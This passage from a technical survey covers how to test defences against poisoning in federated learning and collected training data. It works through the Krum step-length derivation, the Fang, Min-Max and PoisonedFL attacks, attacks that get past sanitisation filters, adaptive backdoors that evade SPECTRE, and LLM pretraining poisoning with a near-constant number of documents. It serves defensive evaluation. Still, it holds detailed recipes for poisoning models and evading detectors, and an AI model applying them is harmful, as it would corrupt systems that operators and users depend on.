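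The realists are right that assuming too many malicious clients can lead an operator to sacrifice accuracy needlessly. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, Krum was only 46.9% accurate, compared with 86.6% for the plain mean, and norm-bounding matched the mean. An operator who chose Krum to withstand an attacker with a fifth of all phones would lose 40 points of accuracy even if no such attack ever came. A tester can keep the attacker's knowledge of the rule and its settings fixed and plot the damage as the share of malicious clients rises from 0.01%. The operator of a keyboard app can then read the left end of the curve, while a group of ten hospitals, where one compromised member is already 10% of the clients, has to look further right.

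## Building a defence-aware attack on federated aggregation

Once the threat model gives the attacker the aggregation rule, the tester has to estimate $\max_a L(a, D)$, the most damage that any attack could do to the defence. Nobody can search through every possible update, because each one may have millions of parameters, so many published attacks search along a single line. The attacker estimates the honest average $\bar{u}$, picks a harmful direction $p$, and sends

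$$u_{\text{mal}} = \bar{u} + \gamma p.$$

The attacker now only has to choose the step length $\gamma$. An attacker who knows the rule can run it privately with different values of $\gamma$ and send the largest step that the rule accepts. Krum accepts an update by selecting it, and a filter accepts one by letting it through. The trimmed mean and the median never accept or reject a whole update, so against them the attacker looks for the step that shifts the result furthest.

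### A worked example with Krum

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Of the 20 clients in a round, 4 are malicious and send identical updates. The 16 honest updates scatter around a common mean, and any two of them are a squared distance $D$ apart. Real updates come close to this pattern when clients have similar data, because independent random errors in a space with millions of dimensions are almost at right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, each honest update is a squared distance $D/2$ from the mean. If the malicious update is a distance $r$ from the mean, in a direction unrelated to the honest errors, its squared distance from each honest update is $D/2 + r^2$.

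With $f = 4$, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its 14 nearest neighbours. Three of a malicious update's neighbours are its own copies, at distance zero, and the other 11 are honest, so its score is $11(D/2 + r^2)$. An honest update has only honest neighbours once $r^2$ exceeds $D/2$, and its score is $14D$. (For shorter steps the honest scores drop a little, but the malicious score is lower still.) Krum therefore selects the malicious update as long as

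$$11\left(\frac{D}{2} + r^2\right) < 14D, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r^2 < \left(\frac{14}{11} - \frac{1}{2}\right)D \approx 0.77D.$$

The malicious update can therefore be about 1.24 times as far from the mean as a typical honest one, and Krum will still select it over all 16 honest updates.

A crude attacker might send an update ten times as far out as the honest ones. Then $r^2 = 50D$, the malicious score is about $556D$, and Krum picks an honest update every time. A tester who tried only this attack would conclude that the defence works.

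Honest updates are nearly as far from the mean as the attacker's step of 1.24, but their errors point in a new direction each round and mostly cancel, while the attacker can push the same way every time. Over 100 rounds, random errors of length 1 typically add up to about 10, and malicious steps of length 1.24 add up to 124. This somewhat overstates the difference, because honest clients retrain from the shifted model and their average starts to point back.

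The attacker can also reverse training by stepping against the true gradient $g$, provided $r$ is larger than $\lVert g \rVert$. In this example the variance $\sigma^2$ of the honest updates is $D/2$, so a reversal becomes possible once $\sigma^2$ exceeds about 65% of $\lVert g \rVert^2$. Krum's guarantee for 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, applies only while $\sigma^2$ is below about a ninetieth of $\lVert g \rVert^2$. The attack works in noisier conditions than the theorem covers, so it does not contradict the theorem.

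For $n$ clients and $f$ malicious ones, the same reasoning gives the longest step that Krum accepts, as a multiple of the typical honest distance:

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{D/2}} < \sqrt{\frac{2(n-f-2)}{n-2f-1} - 1}$$

With 20 clients, the limit rises from 1.00 for one malicious client to 1.24 for four and 2.38 for eight, because each extra copy of the malicious update replaces a distant honest neighbour with one at distance zero.

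### The Fang attack

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* turned this idea into a general method in 2019. Later papers call it the Fang attack, after the first-named author, Minghong Fang. For each parameter $j$, let $s_j$ be 1 if the parameter would rise in this round without an attack, and $-1$ if it would fall. Let $w$ be the global model that the server would have produced, and $w'$ the one it produces under attack. The attacker chooses the malicious clients' models to maximise

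$$s^{\top}(w - w').$$

This rewards the attacker for moving each parameter the opposite way from honest training. The paper also tested moving the model as far as possible in any direction, which worked about as well against Krum but much less well against the trimmed mean and the median.

An attacker who knows that the server uses Krum, and who can see everyone's models, proceeds as follows:

1. Compute $s$ from the honest models.
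2. Take the global model from the previous round, $w_{\text{prev}}$, and craft $w_{\text{prev}} - \lambda s$, which moves every parameter the wrong way by the same amount $\lambda$.
3. Have the other malicious clients send near-copies of it. Exact copies would be easy for the server to spot.
4. Start with $\lambda$ at an upper bound, which the paper derives from the distances between honest models, and run Krum. If Krum does not select the crafted model, halve $\lambda$ and try again.

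An attacker who sees only the compromised clients' data first trains those clients honestly and uses the resulting models as stand-ins for the other clients' models. The attacker estimates $s$ from the average of the stand-ins, then looks for the largest $\lambda$ at which Krum would choose the crafted model over them, adding more copies of the crafted model if no $\lambda$ works. In an experiment with the trimmed mean, the estimate of $s$ was correct for 72% of parameters with 50 clients and 76% with 100.

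Against the trimmed mean, the attacker doesn't need to search for a step length. If honest training would lower a parameter, the malicious clients all send values above the highest honest one. The server trims those values, but it also trims the same number of honest values from the bottom, so the average of what remains is too high. With 80 honest clients, 20 malicious ones and normally distributed honest values, the result moves by about 0.42 standard deviations in every parameter. More extreme values don't move it any further, which is why the attacker's 100 and 1.29 produced the same trimmed mean in the earlier example with five clients. The paper proves that this attack is optimal for its objective when the attacker sees everything. With less information, the attacker sends values three to four standard deviations from the compromised clients' average, which probably puts them beyond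 every honest value. The same method works against the median.

An attacker who knows that the server uses Krum can therefore work out how far to move the malicious updates, while one who knows that it uses the trimmed mean learns that distance hardly matters, as long as all the malicious values are on the correct side.

The paper compared its attack with two cruder ones on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. One drew random models from a distribution fitted to the clients' models, and the other trained on mislabelled data. The table gives the error rates for a neural network trained with 100 clients, 20 of them compromised.

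| Attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Random models | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Wrong labels | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Fang attack, compromised clients' data only | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Fang attack, everyone's data | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Neither crude attack affected Krum, but under the Fang attack the model trained with it did no better than guessing. Seeing the honest clients' data helped the attacker little here, though it helped a lot against the trimmed mean in the simple MNIST classifier described earlier. On images of tumour tissue, a neural network trained with the trimmed mean had an error rate of 0.69 whether or not the attacker saw every client's data.

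Knowing all the training data also helped the attacker much less than designing the attack around the aggregation rule. The paper tried an older data poisoning method, which used all the clients' training data and took ten days on a graphics card to produce 240 poisoned examples. Under Krum, it raised the error rate only from 0.23 to 0.25, while the Fang attack, using only the compromised clients' data, raised it to 0.85. Part of the difference is that the older method could only tamper with data, while the Fang attack wrote the compromised clients' models directly.

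### When the attacker guesses the wrong rule

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* also tested attacks designed for one aggregation rule against a server using another. The experiment used the simple MNIST classifier and an attacker who saw only the compromised clients' data.

| Attack designed for | Server uses Krum | Server uses the trimmed mean | Server uses the median |
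|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Krum | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The attack designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum. It sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean in every parameter, so the whole update is about 3.5 times as far from the mean as a typical honest one. For 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the formula above gives Krum's limit as about 1.28 times the typical honest distance.

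The attack designed for Krum transferred better to the other rules. Compared with an attacker who knew the server's rule, one who always assumed Krum would cause the same error if the server used Krum, 10 percentage points less if it used the trimmed mean, and 2 points less if it used the median. Keeping the choice among these three rules secret would therefore have reduced the error by at most 10 points against a sensible guess, compared with 56 points against a bad one.

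The paper also tested a filter that the attacker had not planned for. The server measures how much each client's model raises the loss on 100 labelled examples, discards the 20 worst models and applies the aggregation rule to the rest. When the filter was used before the trimmed mean, the error rate under the attack designed for that rule fell from 0.23 to 0.12, the same as with no attack. The attack designed for Krum did more damage despite targeting the wrong rule, raising the error rate to 0.18. Under Shannon's maxim, the attacker would also know about the filter, so 0.12 is too optimistic to rely on.

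### Attacks that do not need the rule

A second attack from 2019 went the other way. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, in *A Little Is Enough*, proposed changes so small that any rule would accept them. The attacker computes the mean and standard deviation of each parameter over the honest updates they can see, and moves every parameter $z$ standard deviations from the mean. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, give the largest permitted $z$ as

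$$z_{\max} = \max\left\{ z : \Phi(z) < \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - f} \right\},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations.

If the attacker controls 4 of 20 clients, 7 honest clients must lie beyond the malicious value to complete a majority of 11. The other 9 of the 16 honest clients may lie below it, which gives $\Phi(z) = 9/16$ and a $z$ of about 0.16. The median is then at the malicious value or beyond it. A server that looks for extreme values will flag the 7 honest clients before the malicious ones.

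In the Krum example, moving every parameter by 0.16 standard deviations puts the update 0.16 times as far from the mean as a typical honest update. Krum would have accepted a multiple of 1.24, so this attack moves the update about an eighth as far as it could have.

In 2021, Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr set out to use the part of the acceptable range that the Fang attack can leave unused. Their method, which Shejwalkar restates in his 2023 dissertation, fixes the direction $p$ in advance and searches for the best step size $\gamma$. Like the Fang attack, it starts with a large $\gamma$ and reduces it until the rule accepts, but it then raises $\gamma$ again in smaller steps to get closer to the limit. Halving alone can stop at little more than half the largest acceptable step. With a limit of 1.24, an attacker who starts at 2.4 stops at 1.2, but one who starts at 1.25 stops at 0.625.

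The attacker's objective depends on the aggregation rule. Against Krum, the attacker looks for the largest step at which the server still selects a malicious update. MultiKrum averages several updates, so the attacker needs the server to select all the malicious ones, which also leaves room for fewer honest ones. Against the trimmed mean, the attacker maximises how far the result moves.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three directions for the attack: opposite to the honest average, opposite to the average's sign in each parameter, and along the standard deviations, so that parameters on which honest clients disagree move most. The choice of direction matters a great deal. Against Krum, an attack along one of these directions lowered the accuracy of the model for the Purchase shopping records to that of guessing, but made the MNIST model more accurate.

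Their other two attacks do without the rule. Many defences look for updates that are too far from the others, so the attacker stays just inside the spread of the honest updates. In Min-Max, the malicious update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i \lVert u_{\text{mal}} - u_i \rVert \leq \max_{i,j} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert$$

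In Min-Sum, the total of its squared distances to the honest updates may be no larger than the highest such total for an honest update:

$$\sum_i \lVert u_{\text{mal}} - u_i \rVert^2 \leq \max_i \sum_j \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

In the example with 20 clients, the first condition becomes $D/2 + r^2 \leq D$ and the second becomes $16(D/2 + r^2) \leq 15D$. The table compares the resulting steps when the attacker can see all the honest updates. Krum would select the malicious update in every case.

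| Attack | Does the attacker need to know the rule? | Longest step, as a multiple of the typical honest distance |
|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough* | No | 0.16 |
| Min-Sum | No | 0.94 |
| Min-Max | No | 1.00 |
| Designed for Krum | Yes | 1.24 |

In Shejwalkar's experiments with 20% of clients malicious, the attacks designed for a particular aggregation rule did clearly more damage than the Fang attack. Min-Max and Min-Sum did more damage than *A Little Is Enough* in most settings. The dissertation also separates knowledge of the rule from knowledge of the honest updates, which gives four types of attacker: one who knows both, one who knows only the rule, one who knows only the updates, and one who knows neither.

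### Newer attacks and a common benchmark

By 2025 there were so many attacks that testers had trouble choosing among them. Zhang and colleagues tested 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset and training method. The table gives the global model's accuracy, averaged over the defences, when data is unevenly distributed across clients and each client sends a gradient after every training step. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

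| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 63.0% |
| Random noise | 66.2% | 42.8% |
| Reversed gradients | 42.3% | 44.9% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 31.6% | 57.7% |
| Fang attack | 45.9% | 29.1% |
| Min-Max | 27.6% | 49.9% |
| Min-Sum | 26.0% | 50.6% |

Min-Sum was the strongest of these attacks on MNIST and one of the weakest on CIFAR-10. Averaged over all the CIFAR-10 settings, random noise did slightly more damage than the Fang attack and much more than Min-Max. In the 2019 results, random models had almost no effect. The difference may be because the noise in the benchmark can be much larger than the variation among honest updates, and several of the 17 defences handle large disturbances poorly.

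Averages like these help compare attacks, but an operator runs one defence and needs to know the worst result for that defence. An attack can have a poor average and still be the only one that gets through a particular filter. The benchmark is also weak evidence of how much an attacker gains by knowing the aggregation rule, since Zhang and colleagues describe only the Krum version of the Fang attack. Matching the attack to each defence might have reduced accuracy further.

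*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents an attack called BAPerturb. It treats each defence as a boundary around the updates the defence trusts. A hard boundary excludes everything outside it, while softer ones reduce the weight of suspicious updates. The attacker looks for an update near the edge of the trusted region, keeping its direction close to that of the last global update but its distance large, and then flips the signs of some parameters. The paper does not state whether the attacker knows the defence, but the attack's starting point depends on the type of boundary, so the attacker would have to know or guess the type.

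They tested 13 ways of combining updates, including the plain mean, with up to 3,400 clients and 10% of them taking part in each round. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, Min-Max left the error rate at 5%, while BAPerturb raised it to 69%. The results on CIFAR-10 show how unreliable any single attack can be:

| Defence | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-Max | Min-Sum | FedPerturb | BAPerturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
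| MultiKrum | 83% | 90% | 76% | 14% | 46% |
| Median | 74% | 11% | 75% | 13% | 84% |
| FLAME | 15% | 15% | 15% | 77% | 18% |

FLAME clusters the updates, limits their length and adds noise. FedPerturb, an attack from 2023 that changes only a few selected parameters, raised FLAME's error rate to 77%, whereas the error rate under the newest attack was only 18%. Testing FLAME with only the other four attacks would have missed this weakness. FedPerturb was nearly useless against MultiKrum and the median.

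An attacker can also strengthen an attack by hiding it better. In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that changing all of a model's parameters wastes effort and makes an attack easier to detect. Their add-on confines an existing attack to a small but important part of the network, then adjusts the update until it resembles an estimated honest one. They added it to four attacks, including Min-Max and two versions of the Fang attack. Across eight defences and the plain mean, it more than doubled the error rate on average and multiplied it by up to seven. The results suggest that the original attacks, including those designed for a specific rule, were well short of the worst case.

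### Learning from the model's response

The attacks so far plan each round separately. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that this makes them much less effective. They ran the Fang attack against the trimmed mean on MNIST, with one fake client for every five real ones and an attacker who could see every honest model. For roughly the first 1,000 rounds, about 10% of parameters changed direction from one malicious update to the next, and the model's error rate was high. Later, more than 40% changed direction each time, so the malicious updates cancelled each other out and the model recovered.

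Reversing direction between rounds can greatly reduce how far an attacker moves a parameter. Suppose the attacker moves it by one unit per round. After 1,000 rounds, the parameter is 1,000 units from where it started if the attacker never reverses direction. If the attacker reverses with a 10% probability each round, the distance is typically about 95 units, and at 40% it is typically about 39.

Xie and colleagues' own attack, PoisonedFL, therefore uses one random direction throughout training. Each parameter is given a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, at the start, and every malicious update pushes the parameter that way. A random direction is enough because a model that moves far enough in one stops working.

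The attacker does not know the defence and sees no honest client's data or updates. They need only a set of fake clients, which a laptop can simulate, and the global model that the server sends to those clients. From past global models and their own past updates, they estimate how large honest updates are and scale theirs to match. They also use a statistical test to check whether the global model has been moving in their chosen direction. If it has not, the defence is probably filtering out the malicious updates, so the attacker makes them smaller.

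PoisonedFL got past all eight defences that Xie and colleagues tested on five datasets. In most cases it caused a higher error rate than earlier attacks, even when those attackers could see every honest model. In the rest, PoisonedFL and some earlier attacks all reduced the model to guessing. Xie and colleagues then designed a defence against PoisonedFL that looks for clients whose updates keep the same signs from round to round. The attacker could get around it by flipping a small random share of the signs each time, with little loss of effectiveness.

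This attacker starts without knowing the defence, but can test the model's movement to find out whether the current step is too long. That is the main thing an attacker would have learned by running Krum privately. Hiding the rule therefore delays the attack by some rounds of training but does not stop it. An operator who changes the rule at random during training would make the feedback harder to use.

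*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents Fed-ADR, an attack in which the attacker knows the defence from the start. The malicious clients first send their updates to a server that the attacker controls. This server generates many altered versions of the updates, runs a copy of the defence on each, and keeps the version with the best score. A version scores well if the defence mistakes malicious clients for honest ones and honest clients for malicious ones. The attacker does not know the honest updates, so it uses the malicious clients' unaltered updates in their place.

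One of the defences they tested, MUD-HoG, tracks each client's gradients over several rounds. With 10% of clients malicious, Fed-ADR reduced accuracy under MUD-HoG from 91% to 67% on MNIST and from 70% to 10% on CIFAR-10. The attack was weaker when the malicious clients were less coordinated. On Fashion-MNIST, also with 10% malicious, one controlling server kept accuracy below 35%, but when three independent servers divided the malicious clients between them, accuracy recovered to nearly 75%.

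### How much knowing the rule adds

An experiment to measure the value of knowing the aggregation rule should vary only whether the attacker knows it. The number of malicious clients, the data they can see and the effort put into the attack should stay the same. Comparing PoisonedFL with the Fang attack does not isolate this knowledge, because PoisonedFL also coordinates its updates over many rounds. Its success shows that the older attacks were weak, and an attacker who used the same fixed direction and also knew the rule could do at least as well.

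The 2019 experiments with the wrong rule come closest to a fair comparison. In them, knowing the rule added between 0 and 56 percentage points of error, depending on the server's rule and the attacker's guess. *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar comparison for an attacker with a narrower aim, such as having the model read a handwritten 9 as an 8. The attacker first trains a model that makes this mistake, then looks for updates that bring the global model as close to it as the rule allows. Feedback from the global model made up for most of the missing knowledge of the rule. An attacker who knew the rule succeeded about 90% of the time, while one who did not know it, and adjusted the updates by watching the global model, succeeded 76% of the time.

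Shaaban and colleagues also tested an attacker who wrongly believed that the server was using MUD-HoG. With 20% of clients malicious, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST immediately fell to about 10% when the server was really using the trimmed mean or FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates are too alike. With Krum, accuracy also fell at first, but from around round 30 it recovered to between 60% and 70%. But when the attacker knew that the server was using Krum, Krum did worse on the same dataset than either MUD-HoG or the trimmed mean, even with only 5% of clients malicious. The difference between the two Krum results is large, although the comparison is imperfect because the two tests began the attack at different points in training.

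Krum stands out in both sets of experiments, probably because it selects a single update. An attack that Krum rejects has no effect in that round, while one that it accepts determines the whole result. Under the trimmed mean or the median, every malicious value on the side the attacker is pushing towards shifts the result a little, even if the attack was designed for a different defence. Knowing the rule should therefore help an attacker most against defences that accept or reject whole updates, especially if the attacker would otherwise guess badly.

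The advantage of knowing the defence can be much smaller when compared with a good defence-agnostic attack. In the worked example, an attack designed for Krum can take a step of 1.24, compared with 1.00 for Min-Max. With a single malicious client, both steps are 1.00, while with eight malicious clients out of 20 they are 2.38 and 1.00. If malicious clients are as rare in deployed systems as Shejwalkar and colleagues expect, designing for Krum would gain an attacker very little over Min-Max by this measure.

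That conclusion depends on honest updates being equally far apart, which real ones are not. If two hospitals have very unusual patients, their updates may be much further from each other than the rest are. Min-Max takes its limit from the most distant pair, so it may choose a step that Krum rejects. An attacker who knows the defence is Krum would discover this in a private trial and shorten the step. Against the median, Min-Max reached an error rate of 11%, while Min-Sum reached 75%. Such results suggest that defence-agnostic attacks are often poorly suited to a particular defence.

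Testers should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the worst result. If Min-Max or PoisonedFL does more damage than the attack designed for the defence, the designed attack needs improving.

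## Testing filters on collected training data, and proving limits on the damage

Often a company gathers emails, photographs or web pages into one dataset and trains a model itself, without updates from clients. An attacker can slip examples into the dataset, for instance by opening a user account, but never sees a partly trained model. The company can inspect all the data before training, and the usual defence is data sanitisation, or filtering out examples that look abnormal. Under Shannon's maxim, the attacker knows the filter and its threshold.

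### What outlier filters measure

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters, mostly on problems with two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. Each filter scores every example, discards the most abnormal 5% of each class and leaves the rest for training. Write $x$ for an example's features, $y$ for its label and $\mu_y$ for the centre of its class, which is the average of the examples in it. The filters differ in how they compute the score:

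- The distance filter uses $\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert$, the distance from the centre of the class.
- The slab filter uses $\lvert (\mu_+ - \mu_-)^{\top}(x - \mu_y) \rvert$, which counts only distance along the line joining the two centres.
- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and uses that model's loss on the example.
- The subspace filter finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data, and measures how far the example lies outside them.
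- The nearest-neighbour filter uses the distance to the fifth-nearest example.

All five filters compute their scores from data that may already contain poison. An attacker who knows about the nearest-neighbour filter can place six poisoned examples almost on top of one another. Each has five very close neighbours, so all six look normal, however far they are from the honest data. A tight cluster also helps the attacker get past the loss filter, because fitting a whole cluster lowers the model's total loss more than fitting one stray point.

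The distance filter is harder to shift. Suppose a class has $n$ honest examples centred on zero, and the filter discards anything further than $r$ from the centre. The attacker adds $\epsilon n$ examples, all at distance $x$ in the same direction. This moves the centre to $\epsilon x / (1 + \epsilon)$, so the poisoned examples pass as long as

$$x - \frac{\epsilon x}{1 + \epsilon} = \frac{x}{1 + \epsilon} \leq r, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad x \leq (1 + \epsilon)\, r.$$

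With 3% poison the attacker gains only 3% more room, but with 30% poison the gain is 30%.

The slab filter can do worse, because moving one centre also turns the line between the two. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured the effect on MNIST-1-7, the handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST. They combined the distance and slab filters and trained a linear classifier on the remaining data. When the filter used the true class centres, which no real operator knows, none of their attacks pushed the error rate above 4%, even with poison amounting to 30% of the clean data. When the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data, the error rate reached 40%. The attacker had put nearly all the poison in one place, far beyond the centre of the other class, which moved the estimated centre and turned the slab until it included that place.

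### Bounding the damage from every attack

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang wanted a limit on the damage from all possible attacks, because a defence that survives known attacks may still fail against a new one. They assume the attacker knows the defender's algorithm, citing Kerckhoffs. They also assume the attacker sees all the clean training data, which the maxim does not require.

The argument behind the bound is short. Let $D_c$ be the clean data, $D_p$ the poisoned examples that get through the filter, and $F$ the set of all examples that the filter would accept. Write $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ for the loss of model $\theta$ on one example, and $R(\theta; S)$ for its total loss on a set $S$. The operator trains the model $\hat\theta$ with the lowest total loss on $D_c$ and $D_p$ together. Losses are never negative, so for any other model $\theta$,

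$$\frac{1}{n} R(\hat\theta; D_c) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{n} R(\hat\theta; D_c \cup D_p) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{n} R(\theta; D_c \cup D_p) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{n} R(\theta; D_c) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the attacker's choice of poison. If some model has an average loss of 0.05 on the clean data and a loss of at most 1.2 on anything the filter accepts, then 3% poison cannot push the trained model's average loss on the clean data above $0.05 + 0.03 \times 1.2 = 0.086$. With 30% poison, the limit is 0.41.

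A tester can lower the bound by searching for a better $\theta$. At each step, the algorithm finds the acceptable example on which the current model does worst, then adjusts the model to reduce the bound. The examples it finds make up a candidate attack. The worst-case damage lies between the damage from this attack and the bound, so if the two are close, the tester knows that no attack can do much more damage than this one. Testing with attacks alone gives only the lower end of that range.

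With a filter given the true centres and 30% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues obtained upper limits of 7% error on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. The same filter, again given the true centres, did little to protect IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews labelled as positive or negative. Poison amounting to 3% of the data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The reviews have almost 90,000 word features, most of them irrelevant, which gives an attacker many ways to make poison that passes the filter. An operator therefore cannot assume that a filter that works well on one dataset will work well on another.

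The limits also rest on the assumptions that the model does about as well on new data as on its clean training data, that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter, and that training finds the model with the lowest loss. The last assumption holds for the linear classifiers in the paper but not for neural networks, where an attacker might steer training towards a poor solution. The calculation also needs clean data, so designers can use it to assess a filter, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for a model in use.

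### Attacks that treat the filter as a constraint

The attacks in the 2018 paper start from the filter. The attacker looks for poisoned examples that do the most damage among those the filter will accept:

$$\max_{D_p} \; \text{test error of } \hat\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad |D_p| = \epsilon\,|D_c|, \quad D_p \subseteq F.$$

Koh and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 3%, or about 124 poisoned emails for the 4,137 emails in the Enron spam dataset. The filter discards 5% of each class, so it could in principle have removed all of them.

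A theorem in the paper makes the search easier. For two common linear classifiers with two classes, suppose the examples that the filter accepts in each class form a convex set, meaning that anything between two acceptable examples is also acceptable. Then any model the attacker can induce with many different poisoned examples can also be induced with copies of just two, one for each class. The attacker can therefore crowd the poison together to evade the nearest-neighbour filter without reducing the range of models it can induce. Deleting exact duplicates would not help the operator much, because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

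The remaining difficulty is that the attacker chooses examples but wants to control the model that results from them. One of the three attacks, which the paper calls the influence attack, moves the poisoned examples step by step in whatever direction raises the test error. The other two begin by choosing a bad model, called a decoy, and then look for poison that will make the operator learn it. The attacker gets a decoy by training on the clean data plus copies of test examples with the wrong labels. At the end of training, the pulls that all the examples exert on the parameters cancel out. In the KKT attack, named after the conditions for an optimum that it uses, the attacker therefore looks for poison that satisfies

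$$\nabla_\theta R(\theta_{\text{decoy}}; D_c) + \nabla_\theta R(\theta_{\text{decoy}}; D_p) = 0,$$

where $R$ is again the total loss on a set of examples.

The third attack, min-max, repeatedly adds whichever example the current model fits worst, chosen from the acceptable examples that the decoy fits well. (It is unrelated to the Min-Max attack on federated learning.) Knowing the decoy in advance also lets the attacker get past the loss filter, because examples that the decoy fits well will have a low loss once the operator has trained a model close to the decoy.

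The table gives the test error with 3% poison under whichever of the five filters worked best. Without poison, the error rate was 2.9% on Enron and 11.9% on IMDB.

| Attack | Enron | IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters. An earlier form of min-max, which did not account for the loss filter, raised the error rate on Enron to only 10.0% when the operator used that filter. Accounting for the filter more than doubled that rate.

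The attackers did not know which of the five filters they would face, so they built one poisoned dataset to get past all of them. Shannon dealt with uncertainty about the type of cipher in the same way. Keeping the choice of filter secret would have helped the operator very little.

The attacks worked better on some datasets than on others. The influence attack raised the error rate on Dogfish from about 1% to 8% and hardly affected MNIST-1-7, as the 2017 bounds would suggest. On all ten MNIST digits, the min-max attack raised the error rate from 7.5% to 13.7%.

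Koh and colleagues also tested attackers who were wrong about how the operator trains the model. In one experiment on Enron, the operator used a tenth of the regularisation (a penalty that keeps the parameters small) that the attacker expected. Min-max still caused 22% error against the distance filter, but the influence attack caused less than 10%. In two other experiments, the operator either stopped training after one pass through the data or used a different loss function. The attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter blocked much of the damage. Its scores depend on the model the operator trains, so poison that fits the expected model may stand out under another one. Koh and colleagues recommend that attackers leave a margin against this filter.

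In all these experiments the attacker saw the clean training data and the test set, so the 24% figure for Enron is the damage done by an attacker who knows more than we need to assume under the maxim. The operator could do much better against an attacker who knows the filter but not the data, as Deng and colleagues showed for feature selection.

### Backdoor detectors and poisoners who know about them

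A backdoor barely affects the error rate on ordinary inputs, so defenders look for other signs. A neural network turns each picture into a list of internal values, its latent representation, before choosing a label. In a network with a backdoor, the representations of pictures that carry the trigger tend to form their own cluster, separate from those of clean pictures with the same label. This separation seemed a reliable sign for several years, and multiple detectors rely on it. The operator trains a first model on the suspect data, looks for a second cluster within each class, deletes the pictures in it and trains again.

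Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, asked whether an attacker who knows this can keep the clusters together. Their attacker can add poisoned pictures to the dataset but has no control over training. The attack changes the usual recipe in two ways:

1. The attacker puts the trigger on some extra pictures and leaves their labels correct. The network can then no longer treat the trigger as a sufficient reason to choose the target label, and has to weigh it together with the rest of the picture.
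2. The attacker uses weaker and more varied triggers in the training data than in the eventual attack. In one version, each poisoned picture carries a faint overlay of a random half of the trigger's 16 pieces. Later, the attacker activates the backdoor with the whole trigger at a higher opacity, which makes up for the restraint that the correctly labelled pictures taught the network.

They tested two such attacks on CIFAR-10, along with six ordinary ones. Each attack used 150 mislabelled pictures, and the two new attacks also added 150 or 300 correctly labelled pictures with triggers. The table shows the results for SPECTRE, the strongest of the four detectors they tried.

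| Attack | Success with no defence | Mislabelled pictures that SPECTRE removed | Success after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary attacks | 89–100% | 96–100% | 1–8% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 77% | 7% | 69% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 98% | 0% | 95% |

SPECTRE would have looked nearly perfect if it had been tested only with the six ordinary attacks. The other detectors removed at most 13% of the mislabelled pictures in the new attacks, but they had already missed some of the ordinary attacks. Activation Clustering, for example, removed none of the poison in two of the six.

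Hiding from the detector weakens the attack somewhat. With no correctly labelled pictures, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 89% of the time without a defence, but SPECTRE removed two-thirds of the poison and success fell to 9%. With 200 such pictures, SPECTRE removed nothing and success after retraining was 78%. With 450, the attack succeeded only 57% of the time even without a defence. When the attacker raised the number of mislabelled pictures to 1,000, the trigger became so common that the detectors began to find the cluster again.

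Qi and colleagues used only an assumption common to the detectors, which anyone can learn from a paper's abstract. They did not run SPECTRE on trial datasets to find poison it would miss, as the Fang attack does with Krum. An attacker who did so might need fewer pictures or keep more of the attack's strength, so these results are probably not the worst case.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

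Language models learn from far more text than anyone can read, much of it from the public web. Researchers used to express the amount of text an attacker could poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, even 0.1% is an enormous amount of text, so poisoning seemed to become less practical as models grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they used about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at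 random.

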